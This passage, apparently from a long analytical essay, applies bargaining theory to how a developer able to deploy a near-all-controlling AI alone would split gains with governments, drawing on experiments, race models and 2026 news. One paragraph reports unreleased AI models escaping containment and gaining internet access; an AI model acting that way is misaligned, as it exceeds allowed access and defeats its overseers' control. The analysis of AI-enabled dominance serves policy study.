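The others' payoff if the developer leaves has no effect on the deal, as long as they prefer a share of 12 to that payoff. In Nash's game with committed threats, lowering that payoff by one point moved the deal by half a point. Here, a developer that committed to shutting the others out would only reduce its own payoff from leaving, from 88 to 84, and the deal would be 84 and 16. The others' threats are much stronger than in Nash's game, where they get 12. If they could commit to obstructing a developer that deployed alone, leaving would be worth only 70 to the developer, and they would get 30.

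Safety also matters more to the developer. Raising the chance of an accident from 10 to 20 per cent lowers the value of going alone from 88 to 78.2, and the deal falls to 78.2 as well. When the value of going alone was the disagreement payoff, the same increase lowered the deal only from 93 to 88.2.

All this assumes that the others know what the developer would get alone. Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, points out that a party may offer more than the other side's outside option if it is unsure how large that option is. Suppose the others can make one offer and think that going alone is equally likely to be worth 86 or 90 to the developer. If they offer 90, they keep 10. If they offer 86, they get 14 if the developer accepts and 2 if it goes alone, an average of 8, so they offer 90. If the two values were 84 and 92, the lower offer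 would give them more on average, 9 against 8, so they would offer 84 and the talks would fail half the time.

### Leaving after one's own offer

In the game so far, the developer can leave only after refusing an offer from the others, so the others always get a last chance to keep it at the table. Face-to-face negotiation works this way, since someone can shout a final offer at a departing customer. Shaked compared this with markets where people deal by telephone and a party can hang up as soon as the other side refuses its offer. Under that rule, the developer can say that its offer is final. Shaked found some equilibria in which the others believe this and some in which they do not.

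In the example, the others get only 2 if the developer leaves, so the developer can demand 98 if its final offer is believable. Whether the offer is believable depends on what the developer expects to get by waiting. *On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation* works through this reasoning for a worker with an offer from another firm, and the same steps apply here.

Suppose the discount factors are 0.99 and the developer expects the others to match, in the next period, the 88 it can get by leaving. It would rather leave now than wait for the same amount, so its threat is credible and it gets 98. One full round earlier, when it makes its previous offer, it knows it will soon be able to get 98. It would therefore not leave, and the others can safely refuse a very high demand, so it settles for about 97. Each further round back lowers the figure by almost a point. After ten rounds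 it is about 89.3, waiting is worth less than 88, and leaving becomes credible again, so the figure returns to 98.

If the talks had a known last round, one could find the deal by working backward from it. Without a last round, this method has no starting point, and when offers come quickly the developer can get anything from about 88 to 98 in equilibrium. If the periods are long enough that the developer loses more than about 5 per cent by waiting, it always does better by leaving than by waiting, and it gets 98 whenever it proposes first.

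In *Randomly Available Outside Options in Bargaining*, chance determines after each refusal whether the parties may leave. If leaving is worth a moderate amount, there is again a range of equilibria, and in some of them the parties agree only after a delay. Sloof (2005) compares the two kinds of market in the laboratory in *Opting Out* and reports qualified support for the prediction that first proposers get significantly more when they can also leave after a refusal.

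The difference between 88 and 98 could therefore depend on how fast the developer can deploy. Wickelgren argues that most legal bargaining resembles the face-to-face case, because a plaintiff needs time to go to court and the defendant can make another offer in that time. The other parties could also make another offer if deployment took weeks of visible preparation, but not if the developer could start the AI within minutes of a refusal. A rule requiring public notice before deployment might gain them several points, even if it never stopped a deployment.

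### Is deploying alone reversible?

Wickelgren distinguishes outside options from disagreement payoffs by whether a party can carry out its threat and still bargain afterwards. The seller of a house can go on living in it while she haggles, so the benefit of living there is part of her disagreement payoff. Another buyer's offer is an outside option because she can accept it only by ending the talks.

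One of his cases concerns a miner who has promised to put back the topsoil on a farmer's land. The work would cost the miner $30,000 and is worth only $8,000 to the farmer, so both gain if the miner pays the farmer to give up his right to it. An equal split of the gain would give the farmer $19,000. But the miner can offer $8,000 and never raise it, because the farmer gets no more than that by insisting on the work, and once the soil is back there is nothing left to bargain over. Under a contract for monthly coal deliveries, by contrast, the deliveries go on while the parties negotiate. If each delivery costs the seller 10 more than the buyer pays and is worth 2 more than the price to the buyer, each month without a deal costs them 8 between them. With monthly discount factors of 0.9, the seller's total loss is worth 100 today and the buyer's total gain is worth 20, and the seller pays 60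 to end the contract.

An irreversible act divided into steps is still an outside option, not a disagreement payoff. Wickelgren reasons backwards from the last step, which is plainly an outside option, and finds that every earlier step is one too. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that could take control only in a fixed number of irreversible stages.

If the developer can get 88 by deploying an AI that controls nearly everything, whether that 88 is an outside option depends on why going alone loses 10 points. If the whole loss comes from the risk of an accident, no later deal can recover it, and 88 is an outside option, as in the topsoil case. If the loss comes from sabotage, withheld chips or unwilling obedience, it continues after deployment, so the developer could deploy first and bargain with the others over ending their resistance while receiving its 88.

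Both causes can contribute to the loss. Suppose 6 of the 10 points come from accident risk and 4 from resistance that a later deal could end. If the developer deployed alone, the parties would then split the 4 points equally, giving the developer 90 in total. Deploying alone is therefore worth 90 to the developer from the start, so the first deal gives it 90 and the other party 10. In general, the developer gets 88 plus half of any loss the parties could still recover after it deployed alone.

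This calculation assumes that the others can still make a binding agreement with the developer once it controls nearly everything. Otherwise, they might give up their resistance in return for an unenforceable promise. If they expected this, they would refuse a later deal, and the developer would be back to 88. An AI that enforced agreements against its own developer would solve this problem and so strengthen the developer's position in the first negotiation.

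The breakdown reading fits a developer that might have to deploy before it wanted to, perhaps because thieves had copied the AI or a rival was about to deploy its own. The risk of such an event would raise the developer's share above the 88 it can take anyway only if the event were likely enough compared with the discount rate.

### When the alternative is another deal

So far the value of leaving has been a fixed number. A developer might instead threaten to make a deal with someone else, and the terms of that deal would depend on further bargaining. Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller with one indivisible good and two possible buyers. In each round, the seller picks a buyer to bargain with, and chance decides whether the seller or that buyer makes the offer.

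Suppose exclusive control of an AI is worth 100 to one government and 88 to another. The principle predicts that the developer will sell to the first government for 88, since the second would pay almost that much. Abreu and Manea confirm this when the parties' behaviour doesn't depend on past rounds. If it can depend on them and the parties are patient, any price from 50 to 100 is possible. The price can be low if the developer almost always goes back to the government it has just failed to agree with, because neither government then faces much competition from the other. It can be high if a refusal by the first government leads to long, fruitless talks with the second, because the first will pay nearly 100 to avoid that delay.

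Abreu and Manea show that the principle holds under two restrictions. A buyer's chance of trading, relative to the other buyer's, must not rise dramatically after talks with that buyer fail, and the seller must not approach a buyer in the hope that the talks will fail. They find both restrictions plausible but leave researchers to decide whether the restrictions fit a given case.

The price also depends on how the seller can switch between buyers. In one model in the survey by Binmore and colleagues, the seller bargains by telephone and can hang up on a buyer only when it is the seller's turn to make an offer. The price is then about 50, the same as with only one buyer. If both buyers hear the seller's offers and then bid at the same time, the price is about 88. A threat to deploy alone avoids these complications because its value does not depend on anyone else's consent.

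### What people do in experiments

Economists had often put outside options into Nash's formula as disagreement payoffs, a method known as splitting the difference. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested this method against the outside-option principle, which holds that an outside option is irrelevant unless the bargainer would take it. If one side's option is worth 40 out of 100 and the other's is worth nothing, splitting the difference predicts that the first side gets 70, while the outside-option principle predicts 50. The subjects were students at the London School of Economics who had not studied bargaining theory. According to Wickelgren, the outside-option principle predicted their agreements much better.

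The principle predicts an equal division whenever neither option is worth more than half, but people who like equal divisions would choose that too. Cases in which one option is worth more than half, like the developer's 88, are therefore the most informative. Wickelgren nevertheless takes the experiment as evidence that a concern for fairness gives no reason to prefer Nash's formula, which lets a party use its option to get an even larger share.

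Other experiments set the disagreement payoffs directly and measure how far agreements move with them. In theory, each unit of change in either party's disagreement payoff should move the deal by half a unit. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, found that subjects responded only about half that much. Neither moderately higher stakes nor experience made a difference. A simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs can account for the result, but risk aversion can't.

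In the AI example, if responses were half as large as predicted, the developer would get 71.5 instead of 93. No developer that can get 88 alone should accept that, so the findings from more evenly matched bargainers can't apply here unchanged.

Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, studied such lopsided cases. Subjects earned their disagreement payoffs through a simple, repetitive task, and about a quarter of the time one subject's payoff was more than half of the total they were bargaining over. In some pairs, both subjects made a single demand at the same time, as in Nash's game. Other pairs could exchange proposals freely until time ran out. All subjects knew the total and both disagreement payoffs.

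Subjects responded least to their guaranteed payoffs when they made simultaneous demands and neither was guaranteed more than half. They responded more when they could exchange proposals freely, and also when one party was guaranteed more than half, since an equal split would then cost that party money. Their agreements came close to the theory only when both conditions held. A developer with 88 in open-ended talks resembles the subjects in that last group, which favours a split of 93 and 7 over a more equal one, provided that 88 really is a disagreement payoff.

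Anbarci and Feltovich also describe a 1982 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer in which people did accept less than they could have had without a deal. One party could get roughly four fifths of the total alone, yet many pairs split the money equally after bargaining face to face, knowing they had to sign a record of the agreement together. In a 1985 follow-up, Hoffman and Spitzer let some subjects win the stronger position in a game of skill. Winning it made little difference unless the instructions also made clear that using the advantage was acceptable, and even then the favoured party did not always take all it could.

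## How a race changes the developer's share

The divisions worked out so far assume that delay hurts both sides equally. A developer with rivals close behind may be in more of a hurry than the other side. A race can also end the talks before anyone signs, make deploying alone more dangerous, or make it less valuable as rivals catch up. Some of these effects weaken the developer's bargaining position, some cancel out, and one may strengthen it.

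### Delay that costs the developer more

When offers come quickly, Rubinstein's game gives each side a share proportional to the other's yearly discount rate. If both rates are 5 per cent, the parties split the surplus of 10 equally. If a race raises the developer's rate to 50 per cent, the developer gets 5 ÷ 55 of the surplus, about 0.9, and ends with 88.9.

The table shows the developer's payoff when the others' rate stays at 5 per cent.

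| Developer's rate | Gets 88 while the talks continue | Can leave and take 88 | Cannot go alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93 | 88 | 50 |
| 10% | 91.3 | 88 | 33.3 |
| 20% | 90 | 88 | 20 |
| 50% | 88.9 | 88 | 9.1 |

In the last column, where neither side gets anything until they agree, impatience lowers the developer's share by more than 40 points. Being able to deploy alone limits the loss to 5 points. When the 88 is an outside option, impatience doesn't lower the share, because the developer was already getting only what it could take by leaving.

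The first column describes a developer that has already deployed its AI. A developer that controls nearly everything has no rival left to fear, so the fall from 93 to 88.9 applies mainly to a developer whose lead somebody could still overturn.

Only the ratio of the two discount rates matters, and a race may raise both. If the others need the AI as urgently as the developer needs a deal, both discount at 50 per cent and the split returns to 93 and 7. The same happens if the hurry comes from a shared danger, such as a foreign project that might win and leave neither party anything to gain from a deal. Liang and Xu (2026) point out in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that part of a discount rate can represent the risk that the talks break down. The shared danger adds the same amount to both rates.

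Commercial pressure falls on the developer but not on the government it bargains with. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed competition and profit among the obstacles to a slowdown, and noted that two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, were heading for potentially record-breaking share offerings.

### Patience in negotiations between language models

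Liang and Xu tested how patience affects bargaining by having language models negotiate with each other 9,840 times. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each negotiation, one model played a seller and the other a buyer, and only the buyer knew how strong demand would be. They had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and both got nothing if they failed. Each model's prompt included how much value both sides would lose with every round.

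In one version, the buyer's payoff kept 40 per cent of its value from one round to the next and the seller's kept 90 per cent. In terms of discount rates, the buyer was nearly nine times as impatient as the seller, close to the tenfold difference between the developer and the others. In theory, the buyer should have got about 13 per cent of the surplus, but it got 40 per cent. With the 40 and 90 per cent swapped, it should have got about 91 per cent, but it got 71.

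Patience therefore moved the split in the predicted direction, but only about two fifths as far as predicted. If the developer did as well as those impatient buyers, it would keep about 4 of the 10 points of surplus and end with 92 instead of 88.9.

Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in the split that their design explains, but the design explains only about 15 per cent of all the variation. Most of the differences between individual deals therefore had other causes, including the choice of model. When top models from different companies negotiated, swapping which one sold moved the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. No model could get more than zero by walking away, so the study can't show how models would treat a party that could get 88 alone.

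The models were also slow, taking about three rounds on average compared with 1.25 in theory. Including losses from delay, they lost about a third of the available surplus. Such delays would hurt a developer that is losing ground every week, even if it eventually got good terms.

A firm can tell its agent to bargain as if the firm were more patient than it is. When delay really cost a seller 30 per cent a round, seven of the nine models earned most as sellers when the prompt put the cost at 10 per cent. For buyers, the best instruction varied by model. A racing developer might try to hide its hurry this way. But in the experiment the prompt presented the false figure to the other side as fact, and in a real race the other parties can see the developer's rivals for themselves.

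### When the race ends the talks

A race adds ways for talks to collapse without either party choosing to end them. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state might attack a rival's data centres or chip plants before the rival finished a superintelligent AI, gambling that the conflict would stay limited. Their argument assumes that such an AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. The case for racing rests on the same assumptions. Talks could also collapse because a rival deploys first or because the developer has to deploy before it wants to.

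If the parties settle mainly because they fear such an event, the disagreement point becomes the payoffs they would get if it happened. The figures below are invented, like the rest of the example.

| What ends the talks | Developer and others after the event | Deal |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has to deploy at once | 88 and 2 | 93 and 7 |
| A rival outside the talks deploys first | 2 and 2 | 50 and 50 |
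| An attack destroys the AI | 1 and 10 | 45.5 and 54.5 |

If the three events were equally likely, the deal would be the average of the three, 62.8 and 37.2. A developer that can deploy at any moment would refuse this and take 88, so these dangers reduce its share only while its AI is unfinished. That is also when Katzke and Futerman expect an attack.

When both sides discount at 5 per cent, a developer whose AI is ready gets a share above 88 only if the risk of having to deploy early exceeds 38 per cent a year. If the race also raises the developer's discount rate to 50 per cent, the threshold rises to about 4.3 breakdowns a year, or one every twelve weeks on average, because the developer's impatience lowers its share.

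When a race makes deploying alone more dangerous, a risk-averse developer loses more of its share than a risk-neutral one. Under Nash's rule, raising the accident risk of deploying alone from 10 to 20 per cent lowers a risk-neutral developer's share of the deal by 4.8 percentage points. If the developer's utility is the square root of its share, the same change lowers its share from 88.5 to 79.9 per cent, a drop nearly twice as large.

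### Why racers take more risks

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave an early formal account of this danger in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The risk of disaster can rise with the number of teams and the hostility between them. It also rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities.

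Evidence about how people behave in such a race is scarce. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 338 people online to play companies in a two-player technology race. In each round, players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

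The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, but a winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything. The probability of that loss rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

Neither of the researchers' preregistered predictions held up. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Players chose Unsafe frequently even at the 90 per cent maximum, where a player who always chose it against a Safe rival would expect only about 12 points in a nine-round race, the average length. Two players who always chose Safe would each expect 59.

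The rival's last move mattered most, according to an analysis that was not planned in advance. If a player had just chosen Safe and the two were level, an Unsafe choice by the rival raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 80 per cent.

The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe next by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant in the model that controlled for first-round choices, and not significant in the model that didn't. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

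Every group faced the same competition, so the experiment can't show how people would behave without a rival. It also can't test whether information makes a race more dangerous, because all the players could see each other's moves and progress. If developers do copy each other's shortcuts, a careless rival would make the developer careless too. That would lower the developer's payoff from deploying the AI alone, so the other parties would get better terms.

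### Stalling while rivals catch up

Suppose talks open on 1 January 2027, before the developer has finished its AI. If the AI were ready that day, going alone would give the developer its usual 88 and the others their usual 2. Rivals are catching up, so the developer's payoff from going alone falls by 6 for every quarter before it can deploy, while the others' payoff stays at 2. The developer could finish by 1 July, but it needs a power connection that the others can delay until 1 January 2028.

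Assume for now that an agreement is always worth 100, because the others could restrain the rivals once they had a deal. Assume also that an agreement signed before deployment still binds the developer afterwards.

| First day the developer can deploy | Its go-alone payoff | Deal if this is the disagreement payoff | Deal if it is an outside option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 88 | 93 and 7 | 88 and 12 |
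| 1 July 2027 | 76 | 87 and 13 | 76 and 24 |
| 1 January 2028 | 64 | 81 and 19 | 64 and 36 |

The others gain 6 points under one reading and 12 under the other just by threatening to hold up the connection for six months. Both sides can work out in January 2027 where the talks would end, so the developer would accept 81 under the first reading, or 64 under the second, straight away. The threat is credible because the others lose little by waiting. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, 19 a year later is worth about 18 today, which is more than the 13 they would get without stalling.

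The others gain only because they can delay when the developer could deploy. If the AI would be finished on 1 July whatever they did, dragging out the talks until then would not change the deal, because the January terms would already reflect the developer's weaker prospects in July.

It also matters who takes what the developer loses. Take the disagreement-payoff reading, with the developer able to deploy on 1 January 2028.

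| The rival | Go-alone outcome | Worth of an agreement | Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the talks, and an agreement would restrain it | 64 and 2 | 100 | 81 and 19 |
| Outside the talks, and nothing restrains it | 64 and 2 | 76 | 69 and 7 |
| One of the others | 64 and 26 | 100 | 69 and 31 |

If nothing restrains the rival, the others gain nothing by stalling. The rival takes 24 points that no agreement can recover, the developer bears the whole loss, and the others get the same 7 they would have got at the start, but later. If the rival is one of the others, its progress improves their fallback, and they gain every point the developer loses. A government with a competing national project would therefore gain far more from delay than one without.

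A developer whose lead is growing, by contrast, would rather sign later. Some real companies may be in this position. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The estimate covers only Anthropic's pace, so it does not show whether the company's lead is growing.

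### Haste as a threat

Haste may also strengthen the developer by making its threat to deploy more believable. This argument is strongest when the developer can deploy as soon as the others refuse its offer. It then gets 98 if waiting would reduce its payoff by more than about 5 per cent. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, that requires offers to be about 13 months apart, but at 50 per cent, 39 days are enough.

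The same race may also make solo deployment more dangerous, which makes the developer's threat to go alone less believable. With an accident risk of 20 per cent, going alone is worth only 78.2, so the developer has more reason to wait for a better offer. The offers would then have to be about 83 days apart for the threat to be believable.

Haste can also help the developer when the others aren't sure that it is willing to deploy alone. Suppose some developers would take 88 by deploying, while others fear an accident so much that they would accept an even split. If the others offer 88, they keep 12 for certain. If they offer 50, they keep 50 if the developer is reluctant but only 2 if it is willing. The low offer is better for them unless they think the chance of a willing developer is at least 79 per cent.

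A visible race could push the other parties' estimate above that figure. A developer that would deploy gains nothing from this, since it gets 88 either way. A reluctant developer gains 38 points because the others mistake it for one that would deploy.

The argument that haste is a weakness assumes that the others can answer every refusal with a new offer, so the developer loses from each round of waiting. It also assumes that the developer cannot deploy yet, or that it gets its 88 while it negotiates. The argument that haste is a strength assumes that the AI is ready to run and that the developer can start it before the others can respond, or at least that there is some doubt about what the developer would do. For most of a race the AI is unfinished, so the first set of assumptions probably fits better until close to the end.

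### What developers gave up to wait in 2026

In 2026, AI companies chose to wait several times, and their decisions give a rough idea of how much they lose by delaying. OpenAI paused its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It suspended training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. That pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

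On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that this is a long delay because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

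Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to build the next one, and Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. If "a few months" means three, these delays use up the following shares of a lead.

| Delay | Length | Share of a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 12% |
| Anthropic's waiting rule | 14 days | 15% |
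| Anthropic's training delay | at least 6 weeks | 46% |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | 60 to 90 days | 66 to 99% |

These shares are probably too high, because a company can do other work during a pause and its rivals may be pausing too. If the law bound all the American companies, the pause in the last row would not change their order, but it would use up between a sixth and a half of their lead over Chinese companies.

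In the example, a developer that discounts at 50 per cent a year loses about 5.6 per cent of its payoff by waiting six weeks. Waiting is worthwhile only if it cuts the accident risk from 10 per cent to below 4.7 per cent. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a cut to about 9.5 per cent would be enough. So Anthropic's decision to wait suggests either that it expected a large gain in safety or that it loses less from delay than talk of a race implies.

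Anthropic has described the loss in stronger terms elsewhere. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, quotes Amodei as writing in October that holding back a model called Mythos from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." It also quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors. Investors did not seem worried. WPXI reports that the shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, though Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day.

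The blog's main objection is that nobody outside Anthropic knew the original start date, so outsiders can't check that the company delayed anything. A developer could announce pauses partly to look patient and so get better terms, and a pause is easy to announce when outsiders can't check it.

Few in the industry expect developers to slow down much on their own. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down unilaterally. In September, the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Product launches still continued steadily in early October, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. By 2 December there were no new laws and no real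 enforcement, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

Competition law makes a private agreement among the companies risky. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* reports that Amodei thinks a joint slowdown without a government waiver could break that law, and that a lawsuit already accuses four companies of agreeing to hold back their products.

A legal wait would also change the developer's terms with everyone else. In the dated example, a rule that stopped rivals from catching up until the AI was ready would keep the developer's go-alone payoff at 88. The developer would then get 93 in a deal and everyone else 7, instead of 81 and 19. Such a rule would therefore strengthen the bargaining position of the developers that ask for it, whatever their motives.

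David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, says Amodei's plan is regulatory capture because large companies can absorb the costs and small ones cannot. But the plan would also let the government block training runs and releases, according to Axios. A developer that the government can stop no longer has 88 to fall back on, and would lose far more from that than it gained from slower rivals.

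Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks a slowdown within the United States is not enough. He believes making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume research only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as possible.

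By the logic of the dated example, pausing first is a poor way to open a negotiation, because the American lead would shrink during the talks and China could gain by stalling. Lifland's plan makes more sense if China also fears the technology. Both sides would then lose something by delaying, and China might take the pause as proof that an agreement was possible.

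## Deals made before anyone can deploy alone

Lifland's plan starts from an American lead, but rivals could also negotiate before any of them has one. Suppose two equal governments each run an AI project, and each has a 50 per cent chance of finishing first. The winner becomes the developer. If it deploys alone, it gets 88 and the loser gets 2. The governments can make a deal now, while neither knows who will win, or wait until the race is over.

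If the two parties settle before either can deploy alone, neither has an advantage, so they agree on 50 each. If they wait until one of them can, they reach the usual deal, which gives that party 93 and the other 7.

### A certain 50 or a gamble between 93 and 7

Each government gets 50 on average whether the deal is made early or late. If a government values every extra share of control as much as the last, its only reason to prefer the early deal is that the late talks might fail, leaving it with 45 on average.

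Suppose the numbers are shares of control and each government's utility is the square root of its share. An even chance of 93 or 7 has an expected utility of (√93 + √7) ÷ 2, or about 6.14, the same as a guaranteed share of 37.8. Each government would therefore give up as much as 12 points of its average share of 50 to get the early deal. With these utilities, Nash's rule would shift the late deal to about 93.6 and 6.4, and the gamble would then be worth 37.2. If the winner deployed alone instead of making the late deal, the gamble would be worth only 29.1.

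The gain from settling early shrinks as the race becomes less even. The table shows the smallest guaranteed share each government would accept instead of waiting.

| Favourite's chance of winning | Favourite's minimum | Rival's minimum | Left to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.8 | 37.8 | 24.5 |
| 70% | 56.9 | 22.5 | 20.6 |
| 90% | 80.0 | 11.2 | 8.8 |

An early deal doesn't have to be even. The favourite stops accepting an even split once its chance passes 63 per cent. At 70 per cent, for example, both parties would accept any split that gave the favourite between 56.9 and 77.5 out of 100.

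Forethought works through a starker case, in which the United States and China expect a race that gives the winner 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. For each country, a tenfold increase in resources always adds the same amount of utility. If their chances of winning are even, each values the race the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so a deal that gives each side 100 leaves 9,800 of the 10,000 to share. If one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, about 60 per cent of the total is left to share, and at 99 per cent about 9 per cent.

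Waiting for better information therefore shrinks the gain from a deal, on average. Neither side can expect the odds to move in a particular direction, because it would already have taken that into account, but a move towards certainty reduces the gain by more than an equal move towards even odds increases it. In Forethought's case the favourite may still want to wait, since its position improves on average, but the rival can offer it enough to sign now. In the square-root example the favourite has no such reason to wait. If it has a 70 per cent chance and they share the gain equally, signing now gives it 67.2 for certain, the same as the average share it would get by waiting.

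Other early deals are possible only while the parties are uncertain about how much there will be to divide, or about what is worth wanting. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob will either both get 100 units or both get 10, with even odds, and only Bob minds the risk. He agrees to give her 30 units if they get 100, and she agrees to give him 8 if they get 10. Her average rises from 55 units to 66. Bob's original prospects were worth as much to him as a guaranteed 31.6 units, and his new ones are worth as much as a guaranteed 35.5. In another example, a certain moral theory has a 10 per cent chance of proving correct, and Ava thinks resources will do a hundred times more good if it does. Ben agrees to give her his 50 units if the theory proves correct, and she agrees to give him 6 of hers if it doesn't. The deal nearly doubles the good she expects to do.

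### Why the winner would break the deal

Suppose two parties agree early to an even split, which gives each of them 50, and one later becomes able to deploy the AI alone. Deploying alone would give that party 88, so it will keep the deal only if the penalty for breaking it is at least 38. If the other party would still bargain after a breach, the party that broke the deal could expect 93, and the penalty would have to be at least 43.

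Fearon describes two ways in which rational states can end up at war. One is this kind of commitment problem, in which one state can't convince the other that it will keep to a bargain later. The other is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that both problems, especially commitment, create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence.

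The governments could make the deal easier to keep by giving the winner more. The table uses the square-root utilities again.

| Winner and loser under the early deal | Cost needed to stop a breach | Value to each government before the race |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 38 | 50 |
| 60 and 40 | 28 | 49.5 |
| 70 and 30 | 18 | 47.9 |
| 80 and 20 | 8 | 45 |
| 88 and 12 | 0 | 41.2 |

The first concessions to the winner sacrifice little value. Moving from an even split to 70–30 cuts the necessary penalty by more than half, and each government loses only about 2 points of value. Even an 88–12 deal with no penalty is better than waiting for a 93–7 split, as long as the winner can't break the deal and then bargain for more.

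A modest deal also partly answers the main objection to settling early, that the parties would be making enormous decisions before they understood them. Forethought's example is Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Forethought suggests letting people pledge only a limited part of their future resources, perhaps 10 per cent. If the two governments followed that rule, the winner would hand over 9.3 of its 93, leaving a split of 83.7 and 16.3. Before they knew which would win, that deal would be worth 43.5 to each of them, giving them nearly half of the gain they would get from agreeing to an even split. The winner would gain only 4.3 by deploying alone instead.

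Forethought also suggests that parties let a future AI model void a deal that was unwise given what they could have known when they signed. This could create a loophole in a deal between governments, since the winner may control the model.

The parties can also limit a deal by giving it an end date. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know what the continent's resources would be worth. But a deal over AI that expired after the race would return the parties to 93 and 7, which would give them a reason to race for the strongest position before the deal ended.

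### Making a breach cost 38

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, derive the same condition for a one-sided promise. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. In their model, one state will soon be able to overpower another, which must decide whether to attack before then. A state that would like to break its promise keeps it only if it would lose at least as much as it would gain by breaking it.

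A sacrifice doesn't make a state's promise more credible if the state bears it whether or not it keeps its word. A state that plans to break its promise has even more to gain than an honest one if its rival holds off, so it would make the same sacrifice just as willingly.

Public promises put a state's reputation at risk, but that may not be enough to make the state keep them. Voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign rival if their own country benefited. A state that controls nearly everything also has little need for other states to trust it. Patell and Guest think the state would still have some reason to keep its promises, since ruling as a tyrant is worse than prospering with a good name, but they doubt that this would be enough.

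Governments need inspections to know when to punish violations of a deal. Each government would have to confirm that the other's known AI systems can't or won't help overpower it, and that the other has no secret systems. The second check might require tracking large amounts of computing power inside the other country, and the methods are still immature.

Poor inspection raises the penalty a deal needs. If inspectors would catch only half of all breaches, a risk-neutral winner would keep to an even split only if the penalty were at least 76. If they would catch fewer than 43 per cent, even losing the whole 88 would not deter the winner. A winner with square-root utility is easier to deter, and a 25 per cent chance of losing everything would be enough.

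The rival also has to discover a breach while it can still respond. Forethought suggests that the two powers grow in step and retaliate against small breaches, much as the Cold War superpowers used satellites and on-site inspections to check each other's nuclear arsenals. Each side then faces many small temptations to cheat instead of one large one. The arrangement fails if one side can secretly assemble what it needs to break away, because that side can then gain the whole 38 in a single move.

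#### Chips in someone else's country

A government could place many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little influence and use them remotely. If the government broke the deal, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest prefer this to a deposit of money, because a deposit has to be repaid at some point and the government could wait until then to break the deal. The chips can stay abroad indefinitely while the government still uses them.

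In the game of chosen threats, a lone developer's payoff fell by 18 when the others obstructed it. If losing the chips reduced the winner's payoff by the same amount, the arrangement could support a 70–30 split but not an even one. The winner might also try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to overpower its rival and the host at the same time, since the host could destroy the chips as soon as the attack began.

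The chips may lose their value. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An AI that makes its owner vastly richer would also make a fixed deposit trivial, so the amount held abroad would have to grow with the economy.

#### An AI that refuses, and penalties that nobody has to impose

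The government could instead have its developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that sets out how the AI should behave, and train the AI to refuse requests to attack those countries. If the refusals were reliable, the winner couldn't break the deal, so the size of the penalty wouldn't matter.

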